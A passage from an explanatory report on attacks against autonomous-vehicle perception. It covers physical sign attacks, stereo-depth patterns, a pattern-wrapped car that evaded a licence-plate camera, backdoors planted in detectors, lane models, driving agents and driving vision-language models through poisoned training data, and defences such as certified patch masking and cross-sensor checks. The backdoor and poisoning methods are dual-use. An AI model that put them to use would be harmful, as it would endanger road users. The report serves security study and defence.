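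The same correction can reverse a comparison between attacks. *Seeing isn't Believing* includes a hiding attack and an appearing attack. On the known model, the hiding attack looked about three times as successful as the appearing attack when success was counted by frame. When success was calculated by drive, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. The gap was wider on other models, where the appearing attack succeeded 64.2% of the time and the hiding attack 12.4%.

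The calculated average of 12.6% for hiding attacks on other models is fairly close to the result on real cars, where two of the 12 stop-sign combinations worked. The researchers take this as a sign that memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed. The results for individual cars do not fit that explanation well: the one car without sign memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the only car that the attacks fooled had memory. Memory makes hiding harder in theory, but something else must have protected the car without it, perhaps a model unlike the public detectors.

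There are other reasons to treat the calculated figures as rough. Two of the attacks score higher on unfamiliar models than on the models they were made for, though transfer would be expected to lower their scores. When a score multiplies rates together, one unusually vulnerable model can greatly raise the group's average.

In 2025, Ma and colleagues found evidence for the other half of the prediction. They tested their appearing attack on two commercial systems from leading car brands, again on a sunny afternoon, driving past the false sign ten times in each scenario. Between runs, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. The cars displayed a false speed limit or children-crossing sign in 97% of drives overall. This is far higher than the 6.67% for hiding, but the two studies used different attacks and probably different cars, so the comparison is not controlled. The difference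 does match the Tencent test on lanes, in which a false line was much easier to produce than a missing one.

McAfee's speed limit sign belongs to neither category, because the camera detected a real sign but misread it. How memory would affect such an attack depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. Wang and colleagues left that question to future work.

### Stereo cameras that misjudge distance

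Some vehicles, drones and robots measure distance with a stereo camera, which compares the views from two lenses set a little apart. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. If $F$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the lenses and $D$ the shift in pixels, the distance to the object is

$$Z = \frac{FB}{D}.$$

In a stereo camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart, an object 10 m away shifts by 8.4 pixels between the two images. If the software matches the wrong points and gets the shift wrong by four pixels, it will place the object at 6.8 m if the shift is too large, or 19 m if it is too small. A small matching error can therefore cause a large distance error, especially when it makes the object seem farther away.

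Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed in September, in *Illusion of Depth*, that an attacker can use simple repeating patterns to make stereo cameras misjudge distance. They tested two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. With the ZED2, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer than it was. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, both of which can affect how the left and right images are matched.

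The attack doesn't require adversarial machine learning. Two of the matching methods in the study are conventional algorithms with no learned parameters, so misleading them doesn't count as an adversarial perturbation in the sense used here. But three deep-learning models for estimating depth had a similar weakness, so switching to a neural network doesn't by itself remove the problem.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) that the same errors "can also happen naturally", without an attacker. A fence or a row of evenly spaced objects may be enough to cause them.

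In a real driving test, the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also reproduced the effect in simulation at speeds up to 40 km/h. Unnecessary braking can be dangerous if another vehicle is close behind. However, only the cameras were commercial products. The framework controlled the braking, and a manufacturer's car might combine its sensors differently or require more evidence before it brakes.

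### A patterned car and a roadside camera

A vehicle's own driver can also attack transport cameras. Flock sells roadside cameras whose software reads licence plates and logs passing vehicles, and police forces search the records. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. The pattern was meant to stop the software from recognising the car, not to stop the camera from filming it. Swearingen told reporters that the test "proved it was effective".

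According to Bitdefender, the camera filmed the car correctly but its software logged nothing, although Swearingen said the wheels had been difficult. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that Swearingen had run about 31 million tests over the previous year. He says his patterns can defeat all 11 of the open-source detection programs he tried.

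The large number comes from the search for a pattern. The road trial is much weaker evidence, because one car's pass cannot give a success rate. A convincing test would also send the same car past the same camera without the pattern, since roadside systems presumably miss some ordinary vehicles too. When TechSpot reported the demonstration, the media company that helped to wrap the car had not yet released its video. Swearingen also has an interest in the result, as Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* describes a Kickstarter campaign for the project that shows a possible T-shirt.

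If the claim holds up, a hiding attack would have worked on a commercial product, though such attacks mostly failed against the four cars. But the two tasks are quite different, because a fixed camera sees a passing car only briefly and the attacker can cover most of the object. The consequences also differ, since a missed car leaves a gap in a database but causes no crash.

### What telling the makers achieved

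The clearest fix related to any of these studies was to ordinary software. Tencent Keen Security Lab had also used its break-in to steer the Tesla with a game controller. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability behind this with security updates in 2017 and 2018, before it received the lab's report. The lab confirms that its method of getting into the Autopilot computer stopped working after a 2018 update.

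The makers promised no comparable repair for the errors in perception. Tesla and Mobileye thanked McAfee but did not change the existing cars. Nassi's team told Security Affairs that they had kept both companies informed by email from May to October, but Mobileye still concluded that there was nothing to fix. A break-in is plainly a fault, but when a system misreads a sign, people can dispute whether it should have coped and whether the driver should have noticed. Fixing such an error may also mean retraining a model and checking that it still reads everything else correctly, on hardware that the manufacturer no longer develops.

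Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars. As part of their agreement with the companies, they published a list of five models without revealing which four they had tested. This makes the successful attacks harder to copy. It also means that owners cannot find out whether their car has the vulnerable stop-sign function, and that other researchers cannot check whether a later update has fixed it.

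## Experiments with backdoored transport models

Researchers can test adversarial stickers on road signs with a rented car, but they have no easy way to put a backdoor into a manufacturer's model. They therefore plant backdoors in their own models, usually public designs trained on public data. The results are good evidence of how a backdoored model behaves, but much weaker evidence that anyone could plant a backdoor in a production car.

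### BadNets and the stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays an outside company to train a model. The customer chooses the network's design and checks the finished model on a private set of test images. A dishonest trainer can change anything else, as long as the model passes the check.

The researchers used Faster R-CNN and a dataset of 8,612 US road-sign images in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning signs. A detector trained without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy. They then trained three backdoored versions to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it had a particular small sticker on it. Their accuracy on images without the stickers was 87.1% to 90.2%, and they misclassified 90.3% to 94.2% of the stop signs with stickers as speed limit signs.

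In these tests, the researchers added the stickers to the images digitally. To test a physical sticker, they put one on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, but one photograph is not enough to estimate a success rate.

A careful customer might have rejected one of the three models. Its average accuracy was only 2.9 points below the clean detector's, but its accuracy on speed limit signs had dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%. An ordinary test can reveal side effects like this if it measures accuracy separately for each class.

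Another version of the backdoor could make the detector output any wrong class. The detector with this backdoor correctly identified only 1.3% of the signs with stickers, compared with 82.0% for a detector without a backdoor, so the sticker covering part of the sign explains little of the effect. The researchers found groups of neurons in the backdoored network that responded only when the trigger was present.

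Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial perturbations. Neural networks normally react to particular features of an image, so a backdoor doesn't depend on any flaw in how they work.

### Retraining for Swedish signs

Many developers save time by downloading a pre-trained model and retraining only its later layers for their own task. To test whether a backdoor survives this, BadNets retrained a backdoored detector for US traffic signs on untampered images of Swedish signs, which had five classes instead of the three used for US signs.

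| Swedish detector | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained from an honest US model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Retrained from a backdoored US model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Retrained from a strengthened backdoored model | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The detector with the ordinary backdoor was slightly more accurate than the clean detector on signs without the trigger, so a customer would have had no reason to suspect it. The trigger lowered its accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the clean detector. The backdoor had survived but was much weaker, and the detector still classified most signs with the trigger correctly.

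The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from the strengthened version, whose accuracy on triggered signs was about 25 percentage points lower than the clean detector's. Its accuracy on ordinary signs was also 4.4 points lower, which a customer with a good benchmark might notice. The neurons that responded to the trigger in the US model also responded to it in the Swedish one, because retraining had left the earlier layers unchanged. A developer who retrained the whole network might remove more of the backdoor.

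Backdoors enter models by three main routes, through outsourced training, reused models or tampered training data. In the third, an attacker alters some of the examples and the developer then trains the model honestly. Most of the later driving studies use this route.

### Lane lines in the wrong place

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, tampered with 10% of the training images for four lane-detection models. The tampering was meant to make the models place every lane line too far to one side when an ordinary-looking object was on the road.

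One of the models, LaneATT, had a clean accuracy on city roads of 75.0% before the tampering and 74.2% after it. The attack success rate was also 74.2%. Clean accuracy is the share of points along the lane lines that a model places within 20 pixels of the true line, and attack success rate is the share it places that close to the attacker's false line. LaneATT therefore found the false lines about as accurately as it normally found the real ones, so the 74.2% success rate understates the failure. Another model, ADNet, resisted the attack better, with a clean accuracy of 82.4% and an attack success rate of 68.2%.

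Tampering with only 1% of the images (177) still gave a 64.3% success rate on LaneATT. In a physical test using 100 photographs of real objects, taken on closed roads by day and night, the success rate was 57%. No car used these results to steer, and separate photographs cannot show whether the error would last long enough to make a car drift.

### Sixteen lidar scans

Developers often have people or software review training labels, so an attacker who changes them risks discovery. In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) left every label correct and altered 16 of the 3,260 lidar scans (about 0.5%) used to train PointPillars, a detector that locates objects in three dimensions.

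The researchers then added the trigger digitally to 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists in other scans. The detector reported a car in place of the person in 73% of cases (63% for pedestrians and 83% for cyclists). In almost all the other cases, it detected neither the person nor a car, so the trigger disrupted 99% of detections.

For comparison, the researchers repeated the process, including the tampered training, with a random cluster of points of the same size. This produced a false car in 42% of cases and disrupted every detection. The trigger's design therefore mattered for making a car appear but not for making a person disappear.

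The comparison cannot show how much the tampering contributed, because both detectors were trained on altered scans. A dense cluster of points around a pedestrian might also confuse a detector trained on unaltered scans, in which case part of the 73% would come from an adversarial perturbation, not a backdoor. Testing the same trigger on such a detector would separate the two effects.

The detector's score on ordinary scans also fell by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale. Parsons and Li attribute the drop to the extra round of training that introduced the backdoor, since the detector with the random trigger lost 7.7 points. But that detector's extra round also used altered scans, so its result doesn't show how extra training on clean data would have affected the score.

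The 73% success rate comes from a single training run, using one of 360 combinations of settings that the researchers tried. They chose that combination because it needed so little tampering; the best one reached 83%. When they altered 10% of the data for a second detector and used looser criteria for success, the random cluster produced more false cars than the designed trigger (56.5% versus 47.5%). The designed trigger did better only when they limited the count to confident detections (25.5% versus 8.0%). The study is good evidence that altering a very small share of the data can matter, but the exact success rate is uncertain.

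### Other cars as the trigger

A backdoor trigger can be a pattern of movement as well as an object. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a simulated car swerved or braked suddenly when nearby vehicles moved in a particular way. The driving agents learned from recorded driving, 10% of which the researchers had altered. The paper calls the agents end-to-end, but the simulator gave them a prepared description of their surroundings instead of raw sensor data.

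On the easiest roads, the main agent completed all 100 of its drives without the trigger and failed in 90% to 100% of drives with it, depending on the trigger pattern. On the hardest roads, it failed in 56% to 100% of drives with the trigger and 21% to 33% without it, compared with 18% for an untampered agent. In the worst case, the backdoor nearly doubled the failure rate in ordinary driving, an increase that a developer could notice.

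The attacker also had difficulty making the backdoor respond only to the trigger. At first, traffic that only resembled the trigger made the agent fail in 78% to 100% of drives. Additional training examples reduced this to between 0% and 13%. A backdoor that reacts to similar traffic could cause unexplained crashes during a developer's tests, before an attacker used it.

### Language models that give driving advice

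In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024), Ni, Ye and colleagues assumed that a car maker takes a vision-language model from a dishonest supplier. The supplier fully controls the model, so it can alter as much of the data as it wants. When the trigger, an everyday object, was in the scene, the model advised sudden acceleration towards a pedestrian 92% of the time. Without the trigger, it gave the dangerous advice in 0.3% of real-world cases. These figures count the model's answers, which a separate planner would still have to act on.

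*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes tampering that seemed to improve a model. The researchers altered 2.5% to 10% of the training examples for two sizes of DriveVLM, which answers questions about road scenes. Their trigger combined a visual feature of the scene with a feature of the question's wording. In digital tests, it produced the attacker's answer in 75% to 100% of cases.

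BLEU-1, ROUGE-L and CIDEr measure how similar a model's answers are to reference answers, but not whether the advice is safe. With 10% of the data altered, the smaller model's score on BLEU-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, rose from 62.0 to 65.5, so a developer who watched only this score might have preferred the backdoored model. The other two scores fell slightly, ROUGE-L from 72.0 to 70.1 and CIDEr from 3.20 to 3.07.

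Wang and colleagues suggest that the altered examples made the training data more varied, so the model learned to ignore irrelevant details. That may be right, but three older methods also raised the smaller model's BLEU-1 score, so the effect isn't unique to their backdoor.

The attack success rates call for some caution because they are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that there were only about 20 triggered test cases. If so, a result of 75% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The visual part of the trigger alone had an average success rate of 30% on the smaller model and 12% on the larger one, compared with 85% and 95% for the wording alone. The attack would therefore be much less reliable for someone who could change the street but not the questions put to the model.

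### A rider who vanishes from the forecast

Some experimental driving systems include a video world model, a network that predicts what the camera will record next. A second network plans a path using the world model's internal representation of that future. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) tampered with 5% of the video clips used to adapt a world model called VaViM. The tampering was meant to make the model predict an empty road when an oncoming rider of a particular appearance was in view.

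An attack counted as successful only if the rider vanished from all four predicted frames and the planner kept going when it should have slowed or stopped. This happened in 86.2% of triggered clips, compared with 12.5% for a model adapted on untampered clips. Both models were tested with the same rider, so most of the effect must come from the tampering. With 2.5% of the adaptation clips altered, the rate was 70.0%.

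When the backdoored world model left the rider out of its prediction, the planner kept going in about 93% of cases. The planner had been trained only on clean data, so an audit of that data would have found nothing wrong. Ordinary tests of the world model would not have revealed the backdoor either, because the backdoored version did slightly better than the untampered one on both image quality and the accuracy of the planned path.

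The backdoor sometimes activated without its exact trigger. A rider in different clothes activated it in 24.6% of clips, and a bicycle of a similar colour in 31.4%. The test used recorded video instead of closed-loop driving. Shuai and colleagues did not measure collisions, and they don't claim that the result extends to cars with several kinds of sensor.

### Controllers and switchable networks

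In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues planted backdoors in low-level controllers, which issue the throttle and steering commands. One type they tested, the proportional-integral-derivative controller, has only three main settings, which determine how strongly it reacts to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. These are too few to memorise examples, so the same settings must produce both the normal behaviour and the hidden fault.

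The researchers planted backdoors in controllers by tampering with the operating data used to design them, then tested the controllers in simulations and physical experiments. An outside event, such as a manoeuvre by another car, could trigger the backdoor. In adaptive cruise control, the crash rate was 100% with the backdoor and 0% without it. In lane keeping, the backdoored car steered "62% into the opposing lane". An automated tool that searches for dangerous situations found only one crash in 30 trials, so a developer could easily have missed the fault.

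Another experiment targeted super networks, which contain many smaller networks and switch between them to suit the conditions. According to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, researchers planted a backdoor called VillainNet in one of the smaller networks. The backdoor worked 99% of the time when that network was in use. A super network can have 10 quintillion configurations, so a tester who tried a billion at random would have about a one in ten billion chance of picking a particular one.

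The attacker has a similar problem, because the backdoor does nothing until the car switches to the right configuration. A backdoor in a rarely used configuration is harder to find but also harder to exploit. Georgia Tech also claims that the weakness can affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI, and describes hackers holding a taxi's passengers hostage. The reported experiments support neither claim, because they cover only one type of network and a wrong output from a network does not by itself give hackers control of a taxi.

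### Traffic signals

Learned models can also help control traffic signals. Many are graph neural networks, which represent roads, junctions and vehicles as connected points and predict where congestion will build up. *Exploring Graph Neural Backdoors in Vehicular Networks* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys backdoors in such models and describes how one might affect a junction. In the example, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model classifies a certain pattern of heavy traffic as a clear road. When the pattern appears, the system shortens the green light and a queue builds up.

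This case is hypothetical. Yang and colleagues did not train a signal controller for it, and they report no success rate, delay or queue length. A useful experiment would have to measure the effect on traffic as well as the model's errors, because the same error can be harmless at one junction and serious at another.

Suppose 600 cars an hour reach a junction, and 1,800 an hour could pass if the light were always green. If the light is green 40% of the time, 720 cars an hour can pass and no lasting queue forms. If a backdoor cuts the green time to 30%, only 540 can pass and the queue grows by 60 cars an hour. The same cut would cause no lasting queue at a junction with 400 arrivals an hour. The most likely harm is congestion, because signal equipment commonly includes a separate safeguard that prevents conflicting green lights, regardless of the model's output.

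### Could an attacker reach a manufacturer's data or model?

All these experiments give the attacker some access to the model or its data, but the amount varies widely.

| Experiment | What the attacker can change | Who might have this access |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | The whole training process | A training contractor |
| Ni and colleagues | The finished model | A model supplier |
| Liao and colleagues | Training images and lane labels | A data supplier or an employee |
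| Chen and colleagues | Recorded driving, including the actions the agent learns | A labelling company |
| Shuai and colleagues | A small share of the training video | A data supplier |
| Parsons and Li | Recorded scenes, but not their labels | Someone on a street where the developer records |

Researchers argue that attackers could insert backdoors because many outsiders contribute to a typical model. Chen and colleagues point out that the company Scale AI is credited with labelling two well-known driving datasets, nuScenes and PandaSet, and that a third, BDD100K, used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. They argue that driving companies routinely use such services. Developers also adapt public models, which Shuai and colleagues expect to be common for world models. An employee with access to the training system could insert a backdoor without relying on outside contributions.

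Parsons and Li also argue that even a company that does everything itself doesn't control the scenes in its data, however completely it controls the labels. Its recording vehicles drive on public roads, where anybody can place an object.

The same paper also concedes one of the best counterarguments, that companies that collect and label their own data control the process tightly, which leaves an outsider no natural way to change the labels. Attacks that rely on false labels or false driving actions would then require an insider or a break-in. The datasets that Chen's team names are also research datasets. They show that outside labelling is common in the field, but not that a particular production car learned from labels that an outsider could have changed.

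The size of the training set is another obstacle. Sixteen scans made up 0.5% of a small public dataset, but 0.5% of ten million scans would be 50,000. How much harder this makes an attack depends on whether a backdoor needs a certain share of the data or only a certain number of examples, which these experiments don't show. An attacker on the street also can't choose which recordings the company keeps. If the company trains on one recorded scan in a thousand, the attacker would need about 16,000 recorded scans of their object to get 16 into the training set.

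Secrecy also makes the attack harder to plan. Liao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows which lane model the victim will use. Parsons and Li needed no knowledge of the detector, but they designed their trigger with scans from the same public dataset used to train it. They also inserted the trigger digitally and describe a practical physical attack as an open question. An outsider targeting a secretive company would have to guess much of this, and could check whether the backdoor had worked or had survived the next retraining only by trying it on a car.

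Attacker access is therefore most plausible when developers build on public models or buy data and labels. For a company that collects and labels its own data and trains its own models, the likelier threats are a dishonest employee and a conventional break-in. The street route would be the most worrying if it worked, because it requires neither an insider nor a break-in, but so far the evidence for it comes from digital experiments.

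### Backdoors in vehicles on the road

The researchers themselves planted every backdoor described above. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that backdoor threats "have only been revealed in academic research", although they noted that large technology companies, including Huawei, had warned about the danger.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no vehicle has a backdoor, because ordinary tests would probably miss one and manufacturers rarely let outsiders examine their models. It is somewhat better evidence that attackers have not used backdoors often, since investigators could look for repeated failures in the same unusual circumstances.

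## Defences against altered inputs

A developer can defend a sign reader against altered inputs by training it differently, cleaning or screening the images it receives, running it inside a procedure with a proven guarantee of robustness, or comparing its answers with the car's other information. Backdoors need other methods because the fault is already inside the model.

### Training on the worst case

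Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training. In the notation used earlier, the developer solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

For each batch of images, the training program starts with the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem. It holds the model fixed and searches for the most damaging changes within the limit. It then turns to the outer minimum, the developer's problem, holding those changes fixed and adjusting the parameters so that the model gets the altered images right. The next search is run against the updated model.

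If the search takes ten steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network, a training update needs about eleven times the usual computing. The finished model runs at normal speed but usually makes more errors on ordinary images. In Bunzel's comparison, defended models trailed similar undefended ones by 7.6 percentage points.

The formula's main assumption is that the attacker stays within the set of changes the developer chose. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that adversarial training did little to protect a model that predicts other vehicles' movements. One measure of the attack's effect fell only from 40% to 35%, while the average error in predicted final positions rose from 2.18 to 2.22 m in ordinary scenes. The researchers also point out that the developer must know the attack method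 beforehand, which is not always possible.

### Learning from descriptions

A developer can also try to make a model more robust without showing it any attacks. In August 2026, *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* proposed doing this with written descriptions of signs. A vision-language model describes each kind of sign, and a text encoder turns the descriptions into lists of numbers. Training rewards the sign reader for representing an image in a way that matches the description of the correct sign. A second reward reflects how similar the signs' names are. The developer discards the text components after training, so the defence adds no delay in the car.

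In the physical test described earlier, which used a single altered speed limit sign, the language-trained models read the sign correctly in 12 of 16 cases, compared with 6 for ordinary models. The digital tests were broader, and accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of attack, model and dataset, by between 1.0 and 13.2 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with irrelevant content, one model's accuracy under simulated shadows fell by 6.4 points instead of rising by 12.5, which suggests that the content of the descriptions matters.

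Another team needs to check the reported gains, which put all four models at 99.99% accuracy on ordinary German signs even though they started anywhere between 96.0% and 99.5%. A larger gap is that the study did not test adaptive attackers. The researchers designed every attack on two other models and left attackers with access to the defended model to future work.

### Cleaning the image

Input cleaning processes each image before it reaches the model. The car might compress the image, reduce the number of brightness levels, or replace each pixel with the median of its neighbours. These methods take little computation, but they rely on the attacker's change being fine detail that isn't needed to recognise the sign.

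The distillation study tested several such methods for comparison, with erratic results. JPEG compression improved one model's accuracy against patches by 8.7 points but reduced it against shadows by 11.8, perhaps because a shadow has little fine detail to remove. Randomly resizing and padding the image lowered the same model's accuracy on ordinary signs by 22 points. Averaging the model's answers over several noisy copies of the image lowered its accuracy on ordinary US signs by 71.8 points, but barely affected a closely related model. Each of the nine alternatives performed worse than no defence in at least one combination tested.

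### Finding the patch and removing it

A more selective defence searches for the patch. Typically, a second model marks the suspicious area, the program blanks it out, and the detector processes the rest of the image. This relies on patches looking different from everything else in a street.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defences for detectors that find people. Detectors were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed people and false detections. The attacks cut the average score to 30.7. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5, and two others, PAD and NAPGuard, came within a point of that. NAPGuard located patches much more accurately than any other defence, but NutNet restored more correct detections, so accuracy in locating patches is a poor measure of how much a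 defence helps.

PAD needed about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a moving car. It also performed worse than many of the other defences on photographs of printed patches, because it sometimes mistook people for patches. In a car, that mistake would hide pedestrians even when nobody is attacking the system.

Patches that resembled natural pictures were harder to remove. A fast defence called SAC brought no improvement against one such type. Those patches also did much less harm, since undefended detectors still scored about 73 against them, compared with 34 to 44 for three more artificial-looking types. Retraining the defences on a wider range of patches helped, but unevenly. On a type absent from both defences' training data, SAC's score rose from 4 to 71 and another defence's from 18 to 22.

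### Two rounds of masking

Any defence that looks for a patch may miss it. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids the search by masking every part of the image in turn. The masks must be large enough that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and the masks start $s$ pixels apart, each mask must be $p+s-1$ pixels wide. For a 5-pixel patch on a 32-pixel image, a grid of 36 masks that start 5 pixels apart needs masks 9 pixels wide.

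Suppose a sign shows a limit of 50 km/h, and a patch makes the model read 80.

In the first round, the program makes 36 copies of the image, each with one mask, and the model reads each one. Most copies still show the patch, and the model reads 80 on those. The mask hides the patch on at least one copy, and there the model reads 50. If all 36 readings had agreed, the program would have accepted the answer and stopped.

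In the second round, the program settles the disagreement by adding each of the 36 masks in turn to the copy that gave the minority answer, 50. The first mask already hides the patch, so the second hides only parts of the ordinary sign. The model still outputs 50 every time, and the program accepts that answer. If the program tested a copy that gave 30 with the patch still showing, one of the second masks would hide the patch, the model would output 50, and the program would reject 30 as inconsistent. If no minority answer stays the same under every second mask, the program returns the majority answer.

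This procedure is certain to give the right answer if the model can read the unaltered sign correctly under every possible pair of masks. The proof rules out each way of ending with a wrong answer:

- A wrong answer cannot be unanimous in the first round, because the copy with the hidden patch gives the right one.
- A wrong minority answer cannot survive the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right one.
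- A wrong majority answer cannot win by default, because the right answer would then be in the minority and would have survived.

The argument applies whatever the patch looks like, so it holds even against an attacker who knows the model and the defence. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best version classified 83.9% of unaltered images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 62.1%, meaning that for this share of the test images, no square patch covering 2% of the image could make it wrong.

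### Why hidden digits break the proof

A dog in a photograph is still recognisable when a small square of the image is masked, but a mask in the middle of a speed limit sign can hide the digits, which are all that distinguish it from other speed limit signs.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, measured the effect of masking on 2,000 images of German signs. For a small network with normal training, a mask at the border led to an error rate of about 3%, but each of the four central masks led to a rate of 50% to 59%. With the digits hidden, signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. An image is certified only if the network reads it correctly under all 666 combinations of one or two masks, so a single failure in the middle rules it out. None of the 651 speed limit images was certified.

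Their remedy, published in November 2026, changes the training but not the masking procedure or the proof. The network trains on images with pairs of masks on them, with extra weight on the central masks. The table shows the percentage of signs that each version got right.

| | Small network, normal training | Small network, mask-aware | ResNet-50, normal training | ResNet-50, mask-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
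| Ordinary signs, no masking | 97.9 | 97.3 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Ordinary signs, with masking | 93.8 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 93.7 |
| Certified | 1.7 | 53.5 | 4.8 | 60.0 |
| Patched signs, no masking | 76.1 | 70.0 | 76.6 | 80.7 |
| Patched signs, with masking | 72.8 | 80.9 | 74.6 | 85.7 |

With normal training, the defence slightly lowered accuracy on patched signs. Mask-aware training raised certified accuracy from 1.7–4.8% to 53.5–60.0%, and accuracy on patched signs from 72.8–74.6% to 80.9–85.7%. Saxena and colleagues added the patches digitally, though they call them "real", and designed them to fool the network without its defence, so a stronger attack might lower accuracy further. For the ResNet-50, accuracy under the worst patch of the permitted size must lie between the certified 60.0% and the measured 85.7%.

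The full defence misreads 6.3% of ordinary signs, compared with 0.8% for an undefended ResNet-50. If a car passed 200 signs a day and read each one once, it would misread about 13 a day instead of 2. The defence is also slow when the first-round readings disagree. If each reading takes a thousandth of a second, 666 readings take 0.67 seconds, and a car at 30 mph travels 9 m in that time.

The proof covers one square patch of up to 2.4% of the image's pixels. If a sign 60 cm wide fills the image, this corresponds to a sticker about 9 cm across. The patches in the distillation study's physical test covered about 19% of the sign, so the guarantee would not have applied to them. When a mask hides the middle of a speed limit sign, the network presumably relies on the visible parts of the digits, but it could be relying on incidental features of the dataset. If so, the certified accuracy might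 not carry over to other roads.

A certified accuracy of 60.0% also doesn't show whether the sign in front of a car belongs to the 60%. Checking that requires the correct label, which the car does not have. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines using the model's own answer as the label instead. It proves that if a patch has changed the model's answer on an image that the defence protects, this check never certifies the image, because the mask that hides the patch changes the answer back. The paper's own method uses up to four masks at once. On ImageNet photographs where a patch covering 0.5% of the image had made the undefended model answer wrongly, the method gave the right answer with a valid certificate in 35.1% of cases, while an earlier masking defence did so in none. Certifying the 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

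### Checks across time and cameras

A car's cameras capture the same scene from several angles many times a second, so the car can check whether the images are consistent. *AD²* does this with a small neural network that compares three overlapping camera views at two successive moments. The network labels each moment as clean or as affected by one of the three attacks used in the study's driving tests (blurring, electromagnetic interference and ghost objects).

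In simulation, the detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. But it had trained on examples of the same three attacks, so the test does not show how it would handle an attack it had not trained on. Three simpler methods in the same comparison detected the blurring almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the ghost-object perturbations.

The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems. Only 1,780 of the samples were clean, and a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 17% chance of raising no false alarms on them. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 600. At that rate, a car that ran the check 20 times a second would have a false alarm every 30 seconds on average.

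Other defences check motion. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a method that compares objects' detected positions with those predicted from their earlier motion. It detected fake cars in lidar data with a 98% success rate. PercepGuard checks whether an object's motion fits the label assigned to it from camera images. For example, an object labelled as a pedestrian is suspicious if it moves like a car. An attack that keeps the label correct and only slightly shifts the object's apparent position creates no such mismatch, and PercepGuard raised an alarm in 4 of 400 scenes when tested against one attack of this kind.

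PercepGuard also takes both the label and the motion from the camera, so one attack can corrupt both. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) describes a port-security system that avoids this by using a camera to identify the type of vessel and radar to measure its movement. Checks in cars should likewise use a sensor that the attacker cannot reach. Independent sensors do not prevent false alarms. On recorded traffic, with ship-transponder tracks used in place of radar, the system wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless approaches overall and 12.3% of those by recreational boats.

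### Checks against a map

A map is a useful check on the camera because a sticker on a sign doesn't change the map. In McAfee's test, the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. A car with a stored limit of 35 mph for that road could have detected the mismatch. A map that includes permanent stop signs, as Waymo's does, could also show that the camera had missed one.

Checking the camera's sign readings against a map depends on the map being complete and current. The check cannot confirm a temporary sign at roadworks, and it cannot distinguish a real change of speed limit from an attack until somebody updates the map. The car also needs a rule for choosing between the map and the camera when they disagree. Using the lower speed limit is usually safer, but a false low limit can still slow the car on a fast road. A stored record of signs the car has already detected cannot replace the map, because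 the record can include false signs too.

### Where sensor fusion failed

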